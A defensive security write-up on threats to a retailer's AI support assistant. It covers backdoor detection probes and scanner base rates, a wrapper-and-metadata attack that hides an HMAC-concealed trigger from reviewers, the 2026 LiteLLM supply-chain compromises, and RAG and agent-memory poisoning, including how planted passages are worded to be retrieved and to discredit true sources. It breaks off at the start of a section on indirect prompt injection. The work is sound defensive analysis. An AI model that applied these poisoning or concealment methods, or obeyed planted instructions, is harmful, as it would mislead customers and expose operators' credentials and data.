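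Another approach is to detect a backdoor as it acts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, which did this in experimental models with an AUROC above 99%. This means that, given one case where the model was about to misbehave and one where it wasn't, the probe scores the dangerous case higher more than 99% of the time. The retailer could run a probe alongside the assistant without knowing the trigger. However, an attacker who knew about the probe could train the backdoor to evade it, and a probe might not work on a different family of models.

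### What a scan result tells a buyer

A buyer can't judge from detection rates alone how likely a particular model is to have a backdoor, because that also depends on how common backdoors are. Nobody knows how common they are, but they might, for example, be in 10 of every 10,000 downloadable models. If Microsoft's scanner performed as it did on the fixed-sentence backdoors, it would then find about 8.8 of the ten and miss 1.2.

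The number of false alarms is harder to estimate. The scanner raised none on 13 clean models, but 13 is a small sample. If its true false-alarm rate were 21%, it would still get through 13 clean models without an error about 5% of the time, since 0.79^13 ≈ 0.05. Suppose the rate is only 1%. Then the scanner would wrongly flag about 100 of the 9,990 clean models, and the chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor would be

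8.8 / (8.8 + 99.9) ≈ 0.08, or 8%

For a model that passes the scan, the chance of a backdoor would be

1.2 / (1.2 + 9,890) ≈ 0.00012, or about 1 in 8,100

The table shows the same calculation for the higher false-alarm rate and for a buyer with good reason to be suspicious, such as one considering an unknown account's copy of a famous model.

| Chance of a backdoor before the scan | False-alarm rate | Chance after a positive scan | Chance after a negative scan |
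|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8% | 1 in 8,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 21% | 0.4% | 1 in 6,500 |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 91% | 1 in 74 |
| 1 in 10 | 21% | 32% | 1 in 59 |

A positive scan is more useful than it appears from these numbers, because the scanner also supplies the suspected trigger. The buyer can type it in and see what the model does. In the clean models, the candidate trigger that came closest to a false alarm was a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, which made one model's answers unusually alike. Anyone reading those answers could judge whether they looked like an attack.

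A negative scan is less reassuring than it may seem, because the 87.8% detection rate applies only to the kind of backdoor in the test. If half of all backdoors had triggers that the scanner cannot find, it would detect only about 44% of backdoors, and a negative scan would lower the risk only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,800. The retailer should record a negative scan as "no fixed-trigger backdoor found" and still restrict what the assistant can do.

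### A condition split between two files

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack that even a perfect scanner for weights would miss. The attacker republishes a sound model with an altered wrapper (the code that builds the prompt and formats the answer) and an altered metadata file (which holds settings that the wrapper reads). Despite its name, the attack involves no poisoned training data, and the attacker cannot change the weights or run any other code on the victim's machine.

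If the wrapper contained a plain instruction to change certain answers, a reviewer could spot it. So the attacker splits the condition between the two files and conceals it with cryptography. The wrapper contains a harmless-looking piece of text, called the marker. The metadata contains two codes, a and h. The code a is an HMAC of the marker, a type of hash that nobody can compute without a secret key k. The code h is the SHA-256 hash of the wrapper W after a clean-up step N, which removes comments and surplus spaces. At run time, the wrapper checks both:

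attack active = [HMAC_k(marker) = a] and [SHA-256(N(W)) = h]

If both codes match, the wrapper changes the model's answer, for example by adding text at the beginning. Otherwise, the user gets the normal answer. Arif and colleagues compared this design with simpler versions.

| Metadata file | Wrapper | Answer | How a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Normal | Nothing to find |
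| Contains a readable condition | No trigger of its own | Altered | By reading the metadata |
| Clean | Contains a readable trigger | Altered | By reading the wrapper |
| Contains the two codes | Contains the hidden marker | Altered if both codes match | Only by working out how the two files interact |

They ran the attack with fifteen open and closed models, some of which also handle images, and reported that it activated predictably. Testing many models adds little evidence, because the wrapper acts after the model has answered and would treat any model's text the same way.

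The attack also requires somebody to supply the key k when the system runs, for instance as a server setting, because k is in neither file. An outsider who publishes a bundle on Hugging Face normally can't put a secret on the retailer's server, so the attack is more practical for an insider or a contractor who installs the system. The cryptography conceals the condition, but the wrapper must still contain the code that alters answers, which a careful reviewer could question.

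Even so, the design shows why a team can't approve a system by checking its parts one at a time. A weight scanner correctly passes the model. The two codes in the metadata look like ordinary checksums, and to someone skimming the wrapper, it appears to perform an integrity check. Testing the assembled system may also miss the attack, because it stays off without the key. It also stays off if a tester adds even one line of code to the wrapper to log its output, because the wrapper's hash then no longer matches.

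Digital signatures don't solve the problem, since a malicious publisher can sign its own files. Arif and colleagues propose a filter that verifies the wrapper and logs its behaviour while the system runs. Verification requires a trustworthy copy for comparison, which the retailer lacks if the first wrapper it downloaded was already malicious. A reviewer should trace each setting in the bundle to the code that uses it, and ask why a program that formats answers needs a secret key. For a support assistant, it may be simpler to take only the weights from the repository and write the wrapper in-house.

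## A compromised software component: LiteLLM in 2026

Even if the retailer writes its own wrapper, it still runs other people's software, including the open-source proxy between its website and the model. Suppose that proxy is LiteLLM, which lets an application send requests to many companies' models through a single API. In 2026, attackers twice published versions of LiteLLM that steal passwords and keys.

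A proxy like this is an obvious target because it needs the model provider's access key to forward requests, and a company that uses five providers may keep all five keys in it. LiteLLM also often has access to other sensitive settings on the machine where it runs, according to researchers at the security company Sonatype quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). It is very widely used, with more than 95 million downloads a month according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, although a single company's automated systems may download it many times a day.

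### March: a breach that began in a security scanner

The March attack began with Trivy, a tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Aqua had disclosed an earlier breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but the replacement took a few days and Aqua did not revoke all the old credentials at once. The company thinks the attackers could have used an old credential, while it still worked, to steal the new ones. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy.

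LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes each release. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the pipeline always installed the newest version of Trivy without checking its hash, so it installed the malicious one. The attackers then apparently used credentials stolen from the pipeline to publish on PyPI, the public index from which programmers download Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* also attributes the incident to Trivy, but presents this as the team's understanding at the time.

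On 24 March, the attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, neither of which had a matching release in LiteLLM's public source code. Version 1.82.7 ran its malware when a program loaded LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 also installed a small file that Python processes every time it starts, so the malware ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM. The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and server login keys, and tried to spread to other machines in the same cluster. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* reports that the attack came to light because the package crashed inside a code editor.

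A data-flow diagram of LiteLLM as a running program would not include Trivy, since no customer's request passes through it. The retailer's table of components also omits Trivy, because it lists LiteLLM's maintainers and the packages LiteLLM depends on, but not the tools the maintainers use to test LiteLLM.

### Exposure times and victims

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
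| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC on 24 March | 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October |
| Time as a Docker image (a ready-to-run package) | No malicious image reported | 11:46 to 14:20 UTC |
| What the malware looked for | Cloud credentials, server login keys, passwords, cryptocurrency wallets | Much the same, plus browser logins, login files for AI coding tools, and provider keys stored by LiteLLM |
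| Reported scale | 2,488 corporate domains in one stolen archive | About 49,000 downloads |

The 40-minute window for March may be too short. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that a Google investigation found installations were affected for more than six hours. A company searching its records for the bad versions should use the longer window.

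Estimates of the number of installations need some care too. The security company SOCRadar reasons that LiteLLM has about 3.4 million downloads a day, so 40 minutes means hundreds of thousands of automated installations. At that rate, however, the total for all versions would be

3,400,000 × 40 / 1,440 ≈ 94,000

and many of those downloads would have been of older versions. October gives some idea of the proportion. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports a count of about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version by the cloud security company Wiz. At 23 million downloads a week, a figure from the security company Socket, PyPI would have served about 237,000 copies of LiteLLM in the 104 minutes that version 1.107.0 was available. So only about one download in five was of the malicious version. The same proportion in March would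 mean roughly 20,000 downloads in 40 minutes.

Estimates of how many organisations the March attack affected come from the stolen data. In August, the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153 GB archive of that data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Another company, CloudSEK, counted close to 2,500 exposed organisations, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. A company's domain in the archive doesn't prove that anyone broke into its systems. Martin found no organisation that had publicly confirmed a breach from the October attack by the 26th of that month.

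These totals don't show whether suppliers of training data were among the victims. Stolen credentials could let an attacker edit a supplier's datasets directly, bypassing any web filters. A company that buys training data should ask its suppliers whether they installed any of the three versions and, if so, whether they have replaced every credential on the affected machines.

### October: a key that nobody revoked

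After March, the company behind LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. Dholakia describes in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* how the company separated testing from publishing, stopped using long-lived credentials to publish on PyPI and began signing its Docker images. A release also needed approval from a special account locked to a device in the company's office.

The October attacker got around these measures through a side project. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to 27 May, when a configuration file was added to one of the company's public repositories on GitHub, where it keeps its code. The file contained the master key to the Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents that propose code changes. The company soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but it never revoked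 the master key. Anyone who had already copied the file could therefore still use that key.

To propose changes, the agents needed a GitHub token, a string that a program presents instead of a password. The company had given them one belonging to an owner of its GitHub organisation, with all of that person's rights. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the master key to enter the Agent Platform and took the token. GitHub treats such tokens as having passed two-factor authentication, so the attacker didn't face that check.

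The attacker used the owner's token to run jobs in the company's internal repositories. The jobs collected any secrets available to the build system, including two engineers' tokens. The attacker then tried to make the release process fetch LiteLLM's code from a malicious repository. The change required an approval that the attacker couldn't get, so they used the owner's token to switch off that requirement.

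The attacker didn't need the device in the office either, because the company had temporarily relaxed the rule earlier that week so that it could publish bug fixes more often. Any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start it and another to approve it.

LiteLLM wrote on the day of the attack that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". These controls were not really independent, because an owner could change or remove them. Jensen and Wang concede that the attacker could have used the owner's token to lift the rule about the office device too.

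A threat model of the release process would naturally include the engineers, the release repository and PyPI. It would have revealed this route only if it also showed the data flow from the Agent Platform to GitHub, labelled with the token's permissions. Anyone who wrote "owner of every repository" next to an experimental tool would probably have questioned it. The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its task requires. An agent that proposes code changes needs permission to do that in a few repositories. An attacker who stole such a token could still have proposed bad code, but could not have rewritten the rules for publishing it.

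### The first explanation and the log files

The company initially gave a different explanation. On 21 October, it said it had found an unexpected user account on an internal copy of LiteLLM that was open to the internet. It believed the attacker had taken the engineers' tokens from that system's logs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes included a user's GitHub token in a response, and a proxy that logs responses would store the token too. The company suspected the attacker had entered through a recently patched vulnerability, but had not confirmed this.

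Two days later, it said that some of these beliefs were inaccurate or incomplete and that Jensen and Wang's post was now the authoritative account. According to that post, the owner's token came from the Agent Platform and the other two from the build system, so the logs are no longer needed to explain the theft. Some reporting, such as IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, still gives the earlier version, with tokens in log files.

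The later account also comes from the company, and it omits how the attacker found a key that had leaked months before. It is still credible because it embarrasses the company, and it includes a link to the leaked file.

The logs still belong in a threat model, even if the October attacker never used them. In March, the company had found a bug, unrelated to Trivy, that could copy API keys into LiteLLM's logs. The bug affected installations with a certain kind of custom guardrail (a filter on requests or answers), and anyone with access to those logs could read the keys. The retailer should therefore draw a data flow from the proxy to its log store and list who can read that store. The logs may also contain customers' names and addresses, which pass through the proxy in ordinary conversations.

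### What a valid signature proves

The malicious October release was properly signed. To sign a file, a publisher uses a private key to compute a code from it. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the file came from the private key's holder and hasn't changed since. A build attestation is a signed statement of which repository and automated process produced the file. After March, LiteLLM announced that it was adding build attestations so that users could "independently verify that a release came from us".

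Ankura (2026) explains that in October the attacker ran LiteLLM's genuine release process on a malicious copy of the code, so the signatures looked legitimate. A retailer that checked only for a valid signature would have installed the malware. Signatures and attestations record a file's provenance (where it came from and who changed it), but they don't establish that the code is safe.

The Docker image's build records contained one clue, a source listed as "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real repository, "BerriAI/litellm". A person could easily overlook the hyphen, but an automated check against the expected name would have rejected the image. That check is worth adding, although it wouldn't stop every attack of this kind. An attacker with an owner's rights could put the malicious code in the real repository, though an engineer would be more likely to notice it there.

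An attestation would probably have been more useful in March, when the malicious versions didn't match any public release of the source code. If PyPI's users had required proof that each version came from the normal build process, the attackers would have had to take over that process instead of just uploading files.

In November, the company replaced its stored signing key with keyless signing, in which a signing service checks which automated process is making the request and issues a certificate that soon expires. This leaves no permanent key for an attacker to steal. But the October attacker controlled the release process, and a hijacked process can also obtain a keyless signature.

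### Inventories of components

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the packages in a product, with their versions. An AI bill of materials adds the models and datasets. These lists help a company find out whether it has a component that others have reported, but they can't be used to detect that a new release is malicious.

The security company Aikido discovered an attack in May 2026 that put malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main index for JavaScript, and of two on PyPI. One of the two was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, a package for using the models of the French company Mistral AI. LiteLLM also connects to Mistral's models, so its users had reason to worry. The company replied that LiteLLM contacts Mistral's API directly and never installs the package. A retailer with an SBOM could confirm in minutes that LiteLLM had not installed mistralai,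 and could also find any copy that another of its programs had installed.

An SBOM describes the product and usually leaves out the tools used to build it. LiteLLM's SBOM would not normally list Trivy, and certainly not the Agent Platform. The retailer could have an accurate SBOM for every program it runs and still not know about either route.

An inventory can also miss a bad version that was installed and then removed. If a server installed version 1.107.0 at noon and an engineer went back to version 1.106.2 at three o'clock, an inventory made at four would list only the safe version. Ankura advises users to delete three of the malware's files by hand, which suggests that it might still be running after the change. According to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*, starting Python or its package installer to look for the bad version also started the malware. The retailer therefore needs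 a history of what it installed and when, stored on a different machine.

### Waiting before an update

Both attacks were short, so a rule against installing any release less than a few days old would have kept all three malicious versions off the retailer's servers. The rule works because other people examine new releases during the wait. Several security companies spotted the October version within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid, but LiteLLM's own team took more than an hour to learn of it.

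The rule must also cover Docker images. During the October attack, the general labels "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" pointed to the malicious image, so a server that used one of them could have installed the malware without anyone choosing version 1.107.0.

Waiting also leaves known flaws open for longer. Dholakia's *Security Update* reports a flaw in how LiteLLM checked API keys, which let an attacker insert commands into the database query. It affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including the clean versions before and after the March attack.

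| LiteLLM version | Planted malware | Flaw in checking API keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1.82.6 | No | Yes |
| 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.83.0 | No | Yes |
| 1.83.7 | No | No |
| 1.106.2 | No | No |
| 1.107.0 | Yes | No |

A retailer that reacted to the March attack by staying on 1.82.6 or 1.83.0 would have avoided the malware but kept a serious vulnerability in the program that holds its keys. LiteLLM argues that delaying updates is becoming more dangerous, because attackers can use AI agents to study a public fix and work out how to exploit the flaw it corrects. It plans to distribute the most urgent fixes privately before publishing them. The company sells an enterprise version, so it has a commercial interest in private distribution, but the problem it describes is real. A sensible compromise is to wait several days for ordinary updates and let an engineer approve a security fix sooner,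 after comparing its code with the previous version.

The retailer and LiteLLM could both have delayed their updates. If LiteLLM's pipeline had waited a week before installing a new version of Trivy, it would have skipped the malicious release.

### Keeping credentials apart

The proxy needs the provider keys, but the retailer can keep other secrets out of its reach. The malware searched the whole machine. On a developer's laptop, it could find browser passwords, source code credentials and cloud logins, while on a server that runs only the proxy, it would find little besides the provider keys. The retailer should store the credentials for the order database and the mail sender on another machine, where the assistant's other software can use them and the proxy can't.

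Restricting the proxy's outgoing connections would help even more. In October, the malware sent the stolen data to an address on litellm.dev, a domain chosen to look like one of LiteLLM's own. A proxy needs to contact only its model providers and a few internal systems. If the firewall had blocked all other connections, the malware could have collected the keys but would have had trouble sending them out.

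Many companies run their agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agents' commands can reach. The sandbox would not have contained either version of the malware on a machine outside it, because the malware ran as part of the company's own software and didn't need an agent to act. The server that installs the proxy and the computer of the developer who tests it need their own protection.

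Isolation doesn't protect the conversations, because the proxy has to read them to forward them. The reported malware targeted credentials, but malicious code in the proxy could also copy customers' messages or add instructions to them, much as a malicious chat template does. The software that carries out the model's actions therefore has to check each one itself, for example by refusing to send an order record to anyone except the customer who placed the order.

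A leaked key needs to be revoked quickly. Wiz saw the October attacker testing stolen AWS credentials about four and a half hours after the data left victims' systems, to see which AI models they gave access to. This fits LLMjacking, in which thieves run models on someone else's account and leave the owner with the bill. A spending limit on each key would cap the loss, but only revoking the key would stop the misuse. The retailer should practise replacing all of the proxy's keys at once, since Aqua's slowness in replacing its keys probably helped the March attackers, and one forgotten key made the October attack possible.

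## False passages planted in a knowledge base

An attacker can make the retailer's assistant misinform customers without changing its software or weights. The assistant answers from passages in the wiki and the email archive, and anyone who knows the support address can add to the archive by emailing it. A false passage can mislead customers if it states something untrue, such as a scammer's phone number for refunds, and the assistant retrieves it when a customer asks a related question. The passage doesn't have to contain instructions for the model.

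### How retrieval chooses passages

Before the assistant can search its knowledge base, an indexing program splits every document into passages, often of about 100 words. Another program, the retriever, turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. When a customer asks a question, the retriever turns it into a vector too and scores every passage by its similarity to the question. The system then copies the k highest-scoring passages into the model's input, where k is usually small, such as 5 or 10.

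A common score is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose a customer asks "What number do I call about a refund?", the question's vector is (0.9, 0.4, 0.1), and k is 2. The wiki's contact page, which gives the real number, has the vector (0.7, 0.5, 0.2), so its score is

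0.9 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.85

The attacker has sent the support address an email that repeats the question and then gives a false number.

| Passage | Vector | Score | Rank without the email | Rank with the email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's email | (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) | 1.02 | – | 1 |
| Wiki page on how long refunds take | (0.9, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.94 | 1 | 2 |
| Wiki contact page, with the real number | (0.7, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.85 | 2 | 3 |
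| Wiki page on delivery times | (0.2, 0.3, 0.9) | 0.39 | 3 | 4 |

The email pushes the contact page down to third place, so the real number never reaches the model. The page on refund times does reach it, but doesn't contradict the email. An employee who checked the wiki afterwards would find the contact page correct and unchanged.

### The PoisonedRAG experiment

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) is the founding experiment on this attack. The attacker picks a question and a false answer to it. They can add a few passages to the knowledge base but can't read its contents or query the model. For a planted passage to work, the retriever must rank it in the top k results for that question, and the model must give the attacker's answer when given that passage.

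Zou and colleagues wrote a separate part of the passage for each condition. To mislead the model, they asked GPT-4 for about 30 words that would support the false answer, checked whether a model reading only those words gave that answer, and tried again if it didn't. They needed fewer than three attempts on average. For the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", the text described Tim Cook leaving Apple to run OpenAI.

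To get the passage retrieved, the attacker puts another piece of text in front of it. In the black-box version, the attacker knows nothing about the retriever and uses the question itself, since no text is more similar to the question. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and uses them to alter the added text until the passage's vector is as close as possible to the question's.

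The experiment used 100 questions from each of three datasets, with five passages planted per question. The table gives the attack success rates with Google's PaLM 2 as the model and five passages retrieved per question (k = 5).

| Dataset | Genuine passages | Black-box | White-box | False text without the retrieval part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% | 69% |
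| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 99% | 94% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 91% | 90% | 57% |

The black-box attack succeeded at least 88% of the time on all eight models tested. Access to the retriever made little difference because the black-box passages already ranked high enough. Planting only the question, with no false text after it, worked at most 6% of the time. The size of the knowledge base hardly mattered. With 21 million Wikipedia passages, the black-box attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time, presumably because a planted passage competes only with the few others on the same subject.

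The attack is also hard to notice in general testing. When the researchers asked 1,000 other questions, the black-box passages appeared in the results for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers.

Retrieving more passages was the most effective of the four defences tested. When the system retrieved 50 passages per question, only about a tenth of the retrieved text was false, and the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41%. Rewording the question before the search lowered the black-box attack's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. Filtering out text with high perplexity failed because GPT-4 writes fluently, and removing exact duplicates had no effect because every planted passage was worded differently.

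That last result points to a weakness in the headline figures. With five planted passages and a k of 5, nearly everything the model read came from the attacker. A model that repeats a false answer under those conditions is doing what it is meant to do in a RAG system, and the experiment provides little evidence of how it would weigh one false passage against several true ones.

### One false passage among true ones

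*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one passage per question. Because other passages outnumber it, the attacker writes it to discredit them. It attributes the correct answer to many outdated sources and claims that the latest data confirm the false one.

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) reports that this attack originally succeeded 95% of the time on Natural Questions. It tests the attack on a newer model, GPT-5-mini, in four kinds of system. Each test had one planted passage among 2.68 million and used 921 questions for which a correct passage ranked in the top ten. For comparison, Korn also planted plain false passages, which did not repeat the question or attack other sources. The rates below count only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack.

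| System | How it reads the knowledge base | Plain false passage | Passage that discredits the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | Reads the top ten passages together | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Agent | Can search again and look up single documents | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Debate (MADAM-RAG) | Ten copies of the model read one passage each, then argue | 28.0% | 45.5% |
| Recursive language model | Writes code to sort through about 2,600 passages | 16.1% | 24.4% |

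The wording of the planted passages mattered more than their retrieval ranking. The ordinary system retrieved the plain passages only about 61.5% of the time, against nearly 100% for the others. But even when it retrieved a plain passage, it gave the false answer to only 49.3% of the questions, compared with 81.9% for the others. A defence that only makes planted passages harder to retrieve would therefore leave most of the attack's advantage in place.

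The recursive system's low rate may come from better reasoning or from having so many true passages to read, and Korn says the experiment can't separate the two. The debate system is less useful than it looks, because it gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack. GPT-5-mini may also have learned many of these Wikipedia facts in training, which would help it reject a false answer. It has learned nothing about the retailer's refund line, so the retailer should probably expect higher rates than these.

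Real systems also split and rewrite documents before storing them, which weakens the attack. *Confundo* (2026) points out that this can separate the false claim from the text that gets it retrieved, and that even slight rephrasing can halve the attack's effectiveness. But *Confundo* then develops passages meant to survive splitting and rewriting, so the retailer shouldn't rely on this processing for protection. A two-sentence email may also fit into one passage and never be split.

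An attacker may also have rivals, for instance several sellers who each want the assistant to recommend their own product. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested competing attacks with reworded questions, since an attacker rarely knows a customer's exact words. The white-box version of PoisonedRAG did very well on its own, but its performance fell sharply against competitors, and the simpler black-box version overtook it. A success rate measured with a single attacker is therefore a poor guide to which attack would win when many attackers target the same knowledge base.

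Reported success rates also depend on how researchers count successes. Zou and colleagues counted any answer that contained the attacker's chosen words, but an answer can mention a false claim in order to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, gave Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, one planted passage for each of 100 HotpotQA questions. The attacker's words appeared in 60 answers, but a second language model judged that only 35 endorsed the false claim (it was unsure about nine). Zou and colleagues had checked some of their results by hand and found only small differences, but they had given their models hardly any true passages that might have led the models to reject the false claims.

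Dahal and Xiong also tried a simple defence, an added instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence. The instruction increased the share of answers endorsing the false claim from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions.

### False entries in an agent's memory

Many agents keep a memory of notes from earlier sessions and search it much as a RAG system searches its knowledge base. *AgentPoison* (2024) attacks both kinds of store with a specially chosen trigger phrase. Any request containing the phrase gets a vector far from those of normal requests and close to those of the attacker's entries, so the agent retrieves these entries. The attack worked on three agents and required no model training, but the trigger has to appear in the request.

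Later attacks get the agent to write the false entry itself, though their early results call for some caution. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that one attack, using only ordinary requests to the agent, reportedly planted its entries over 95% of the time, but mostly in idealised conditions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises another attack that worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent.

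Recent assistants still store false memories readily. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the attacker's chosen memory in 24 of 25 attempts. The planted memories worked best when they looked like useful background, such as a user preference or a rule for the task. In tests of the models' answers, the whole attack succeeded 41% to 74% of the time when the user's later request was related to the memory, and at most 1% of the time when it wasn't. In tests of agents' actions, the figures were 3% to 66% and at most 5%.

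*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted text through five memory systems over long series of tasks. The text was meant to make the agent act, not just to plant false content, but it could take the form of a false statement about the user, such as a preference for forwarding invoices to a certain address. The agent read it once, in the result of an ordinary tool call. When the text was tuned to each memory system, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 9% to 46% of later tasks of the same kind.

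The attack weakened when about 50 harmless conversations were loaded into each system before a mixed series of tasks. In one system, Letta, this cut the share of later tasks that retrieved the planted text from 56% to 8%, and the agent never acted on it. In another, Memora, the agent still acted on the planted text in 5% of later tasks. Because the series were long, 45% of them included at least one such task.

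Deleting a false entry from an agent's memory may not remove the falsehood, because an agent that acts on the entry may save a note about what it did that repeats the false claim. In a system called A-MEM, with the tuned text, about 63% of the tasks that retrieved planted content retrieved at least one entry created or rewritten after the original. If the retailer gave its assistant a memory, a customer's claim that "support agreed to waive my return fees" could spread this way.

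*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to save and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit. The retailer could therefore lower the risk by having the assistant save less, though this would make it somewhat less useful.

### Answering from each passage separately

A false passage can discredit true ones because the model reads them all together. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence, RobustRAG, that prevents this. In its simplest form, the model answers the question separately from each passage, and the system combines the answers. A planted passage can change only one of those answers, however persuasive it is. For example, *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes a false document that claims several sources agree with it, but under RobustRAG it would still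 produce only one answer.

For multiple-choice questions, the system can take a vote, and Xiang and colleagues show when the result is safe. Suppose the attacker can add m passages to the top k. These push out the m lowest-ranked genuine passages and leave k − m. If v₁ is the number of votes for the leading answer among those that remain, and v₂ the number for the runner-up, no attacker can change the result as long as

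v₁ − v₂ > m

Suppose k is 10 and one of the retrieved passages is planted. If six of the nine genuine passages support the right answer, two support a wrong one and one supports neither, the right answer leads by four. The result is safe because the lead is greater than m, the number of planted passages. With four planted passages, only six genuine ones remain. Even if those split five to one for the right answer, the lead of four only equals m, and the attacker can force a tie. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes, even if they know exactly how the defence works, but it doesn't help if most genuine passages are wrong.

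Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" are the same answer. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each one, and discards those below a threshold. The model then answers the question again using the remaining keywords, without the passages. To check the guarantee for a particular question, the researchers work out which keywords the attacker could push above or below the threshold and test every combination.

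Without an attack, RobustRAG answered 71% of a set of news questions correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. The guarantee held for 38% of the questions. RobustRAG also reduced the success rate of actual attacks from over 90% to about 10%. In most of the evaluation, the attacker controlled one passage in ten.

Dahal and Xiong got weaker results when they tested an adapted version with Llama 3 8B and a k of 5. With one planted passage, this version reduced the number of answers endorsing the false claim from 42 to 20 in 100 on Natural Questions, but had little effect on HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions often require facts from two articles, which a model can't combine if it reads one passage at a time. With five planted passages, 57% of answers on Natural Questions and 71% on HotpotQA endorsed the false claim, excluding those the judge was unsure about. The condition implies this result,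 because hardly any genuine passages would be left in the vote.

In the same test, a defence called TrustRAG, which filters the passages and tries to resolve conflicts between them, did much better. Even with five planted passages, no more than about 10% of its answers endorsed the false claim. However, it lacks the kind of guarantee RobustRAG has, and Xiang and colleagues warn that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken defences that had only passed tests. Planting more passages defeated a detector based on similarity scores, which caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when there was one planted passage and none when there were five.

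Voting has a more basic problem for the retailer because the refund number appears on only one page of the wiki, whereas many web pages may agree on the height of a mountain. An attacker could tie the vote with one planted email and win it with two.

### Who can write to which source

The retailer can avoid the vote by keeping strangers' text out of the answers to certain questions. This defence depends on who can write documents, whereas most access rules control who can read them.

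Ward and Harguess (2025), in *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, distinguish outsiders from insiders. An outsider has to find a channel that accepts documents, such as an upload form. An insider already has access and can skip the reconnaissance, which makes the attack faster and possibly harder to detect. Employees can also add false content by accident when they upload an unchecked document. Ward and Harguess recommend access controls and continuous checks while the data is in use, but they estimate how well their controls work rather than measure it.

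The retailer could start by having the indexing program record the source of every passage. For questions about phone numbers, prices and policies, the retriever would then search only wiki pages that a named employee has approved. In the numerical example, this would remove the attacker's email from the ranking and return the contact page to second place. Customer emails would be searchable only in a conversation with the customer who sent them, so an attacker's email could reach another customer only if the attacker had forged that customer's address as the sender.

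The same rule works for an agent's memory. Each entry should record who supplied the information, and any later entry based on it should keep that record. The assistant could then treat "support agreed to waive my return fees" as something the customer said, and an employee who discovered a false entry could find and delete its copies.

These restrictions exclude the useful information that other customers' emails sometimes contain, such as a fix for a faulty product, until an employee checks it and adds it to the wiki. The remaining weakness is that false claims can still enter through employees' accounts. An employee might paste a supplier's false claim into an approved page, where it would be trusted like the rest of the wiki, and an attacker with a stolen password could do the same. The retailer should therefore require a second person to approve changes to the few pages where a false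 statement would do the most harm, and keep old versions so that it can undo a bad edit.

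## Instructions hidden in retrieved documents: the EchoLeak case

A stranger's email can misinform the retailer's customers. It can also contain instructions, and if the assistant follows them, the stranger can use the order lookup and the mail sender without typing anything into the chat window.

Greshake and colleagues gave the first clear account of this attack, indirect prompt injection, in 2023. In their demonstration, as summarised in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), hidden text on a web page caused a chatbot to override its system rules.

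### Why a model has no firm line between instructions and data

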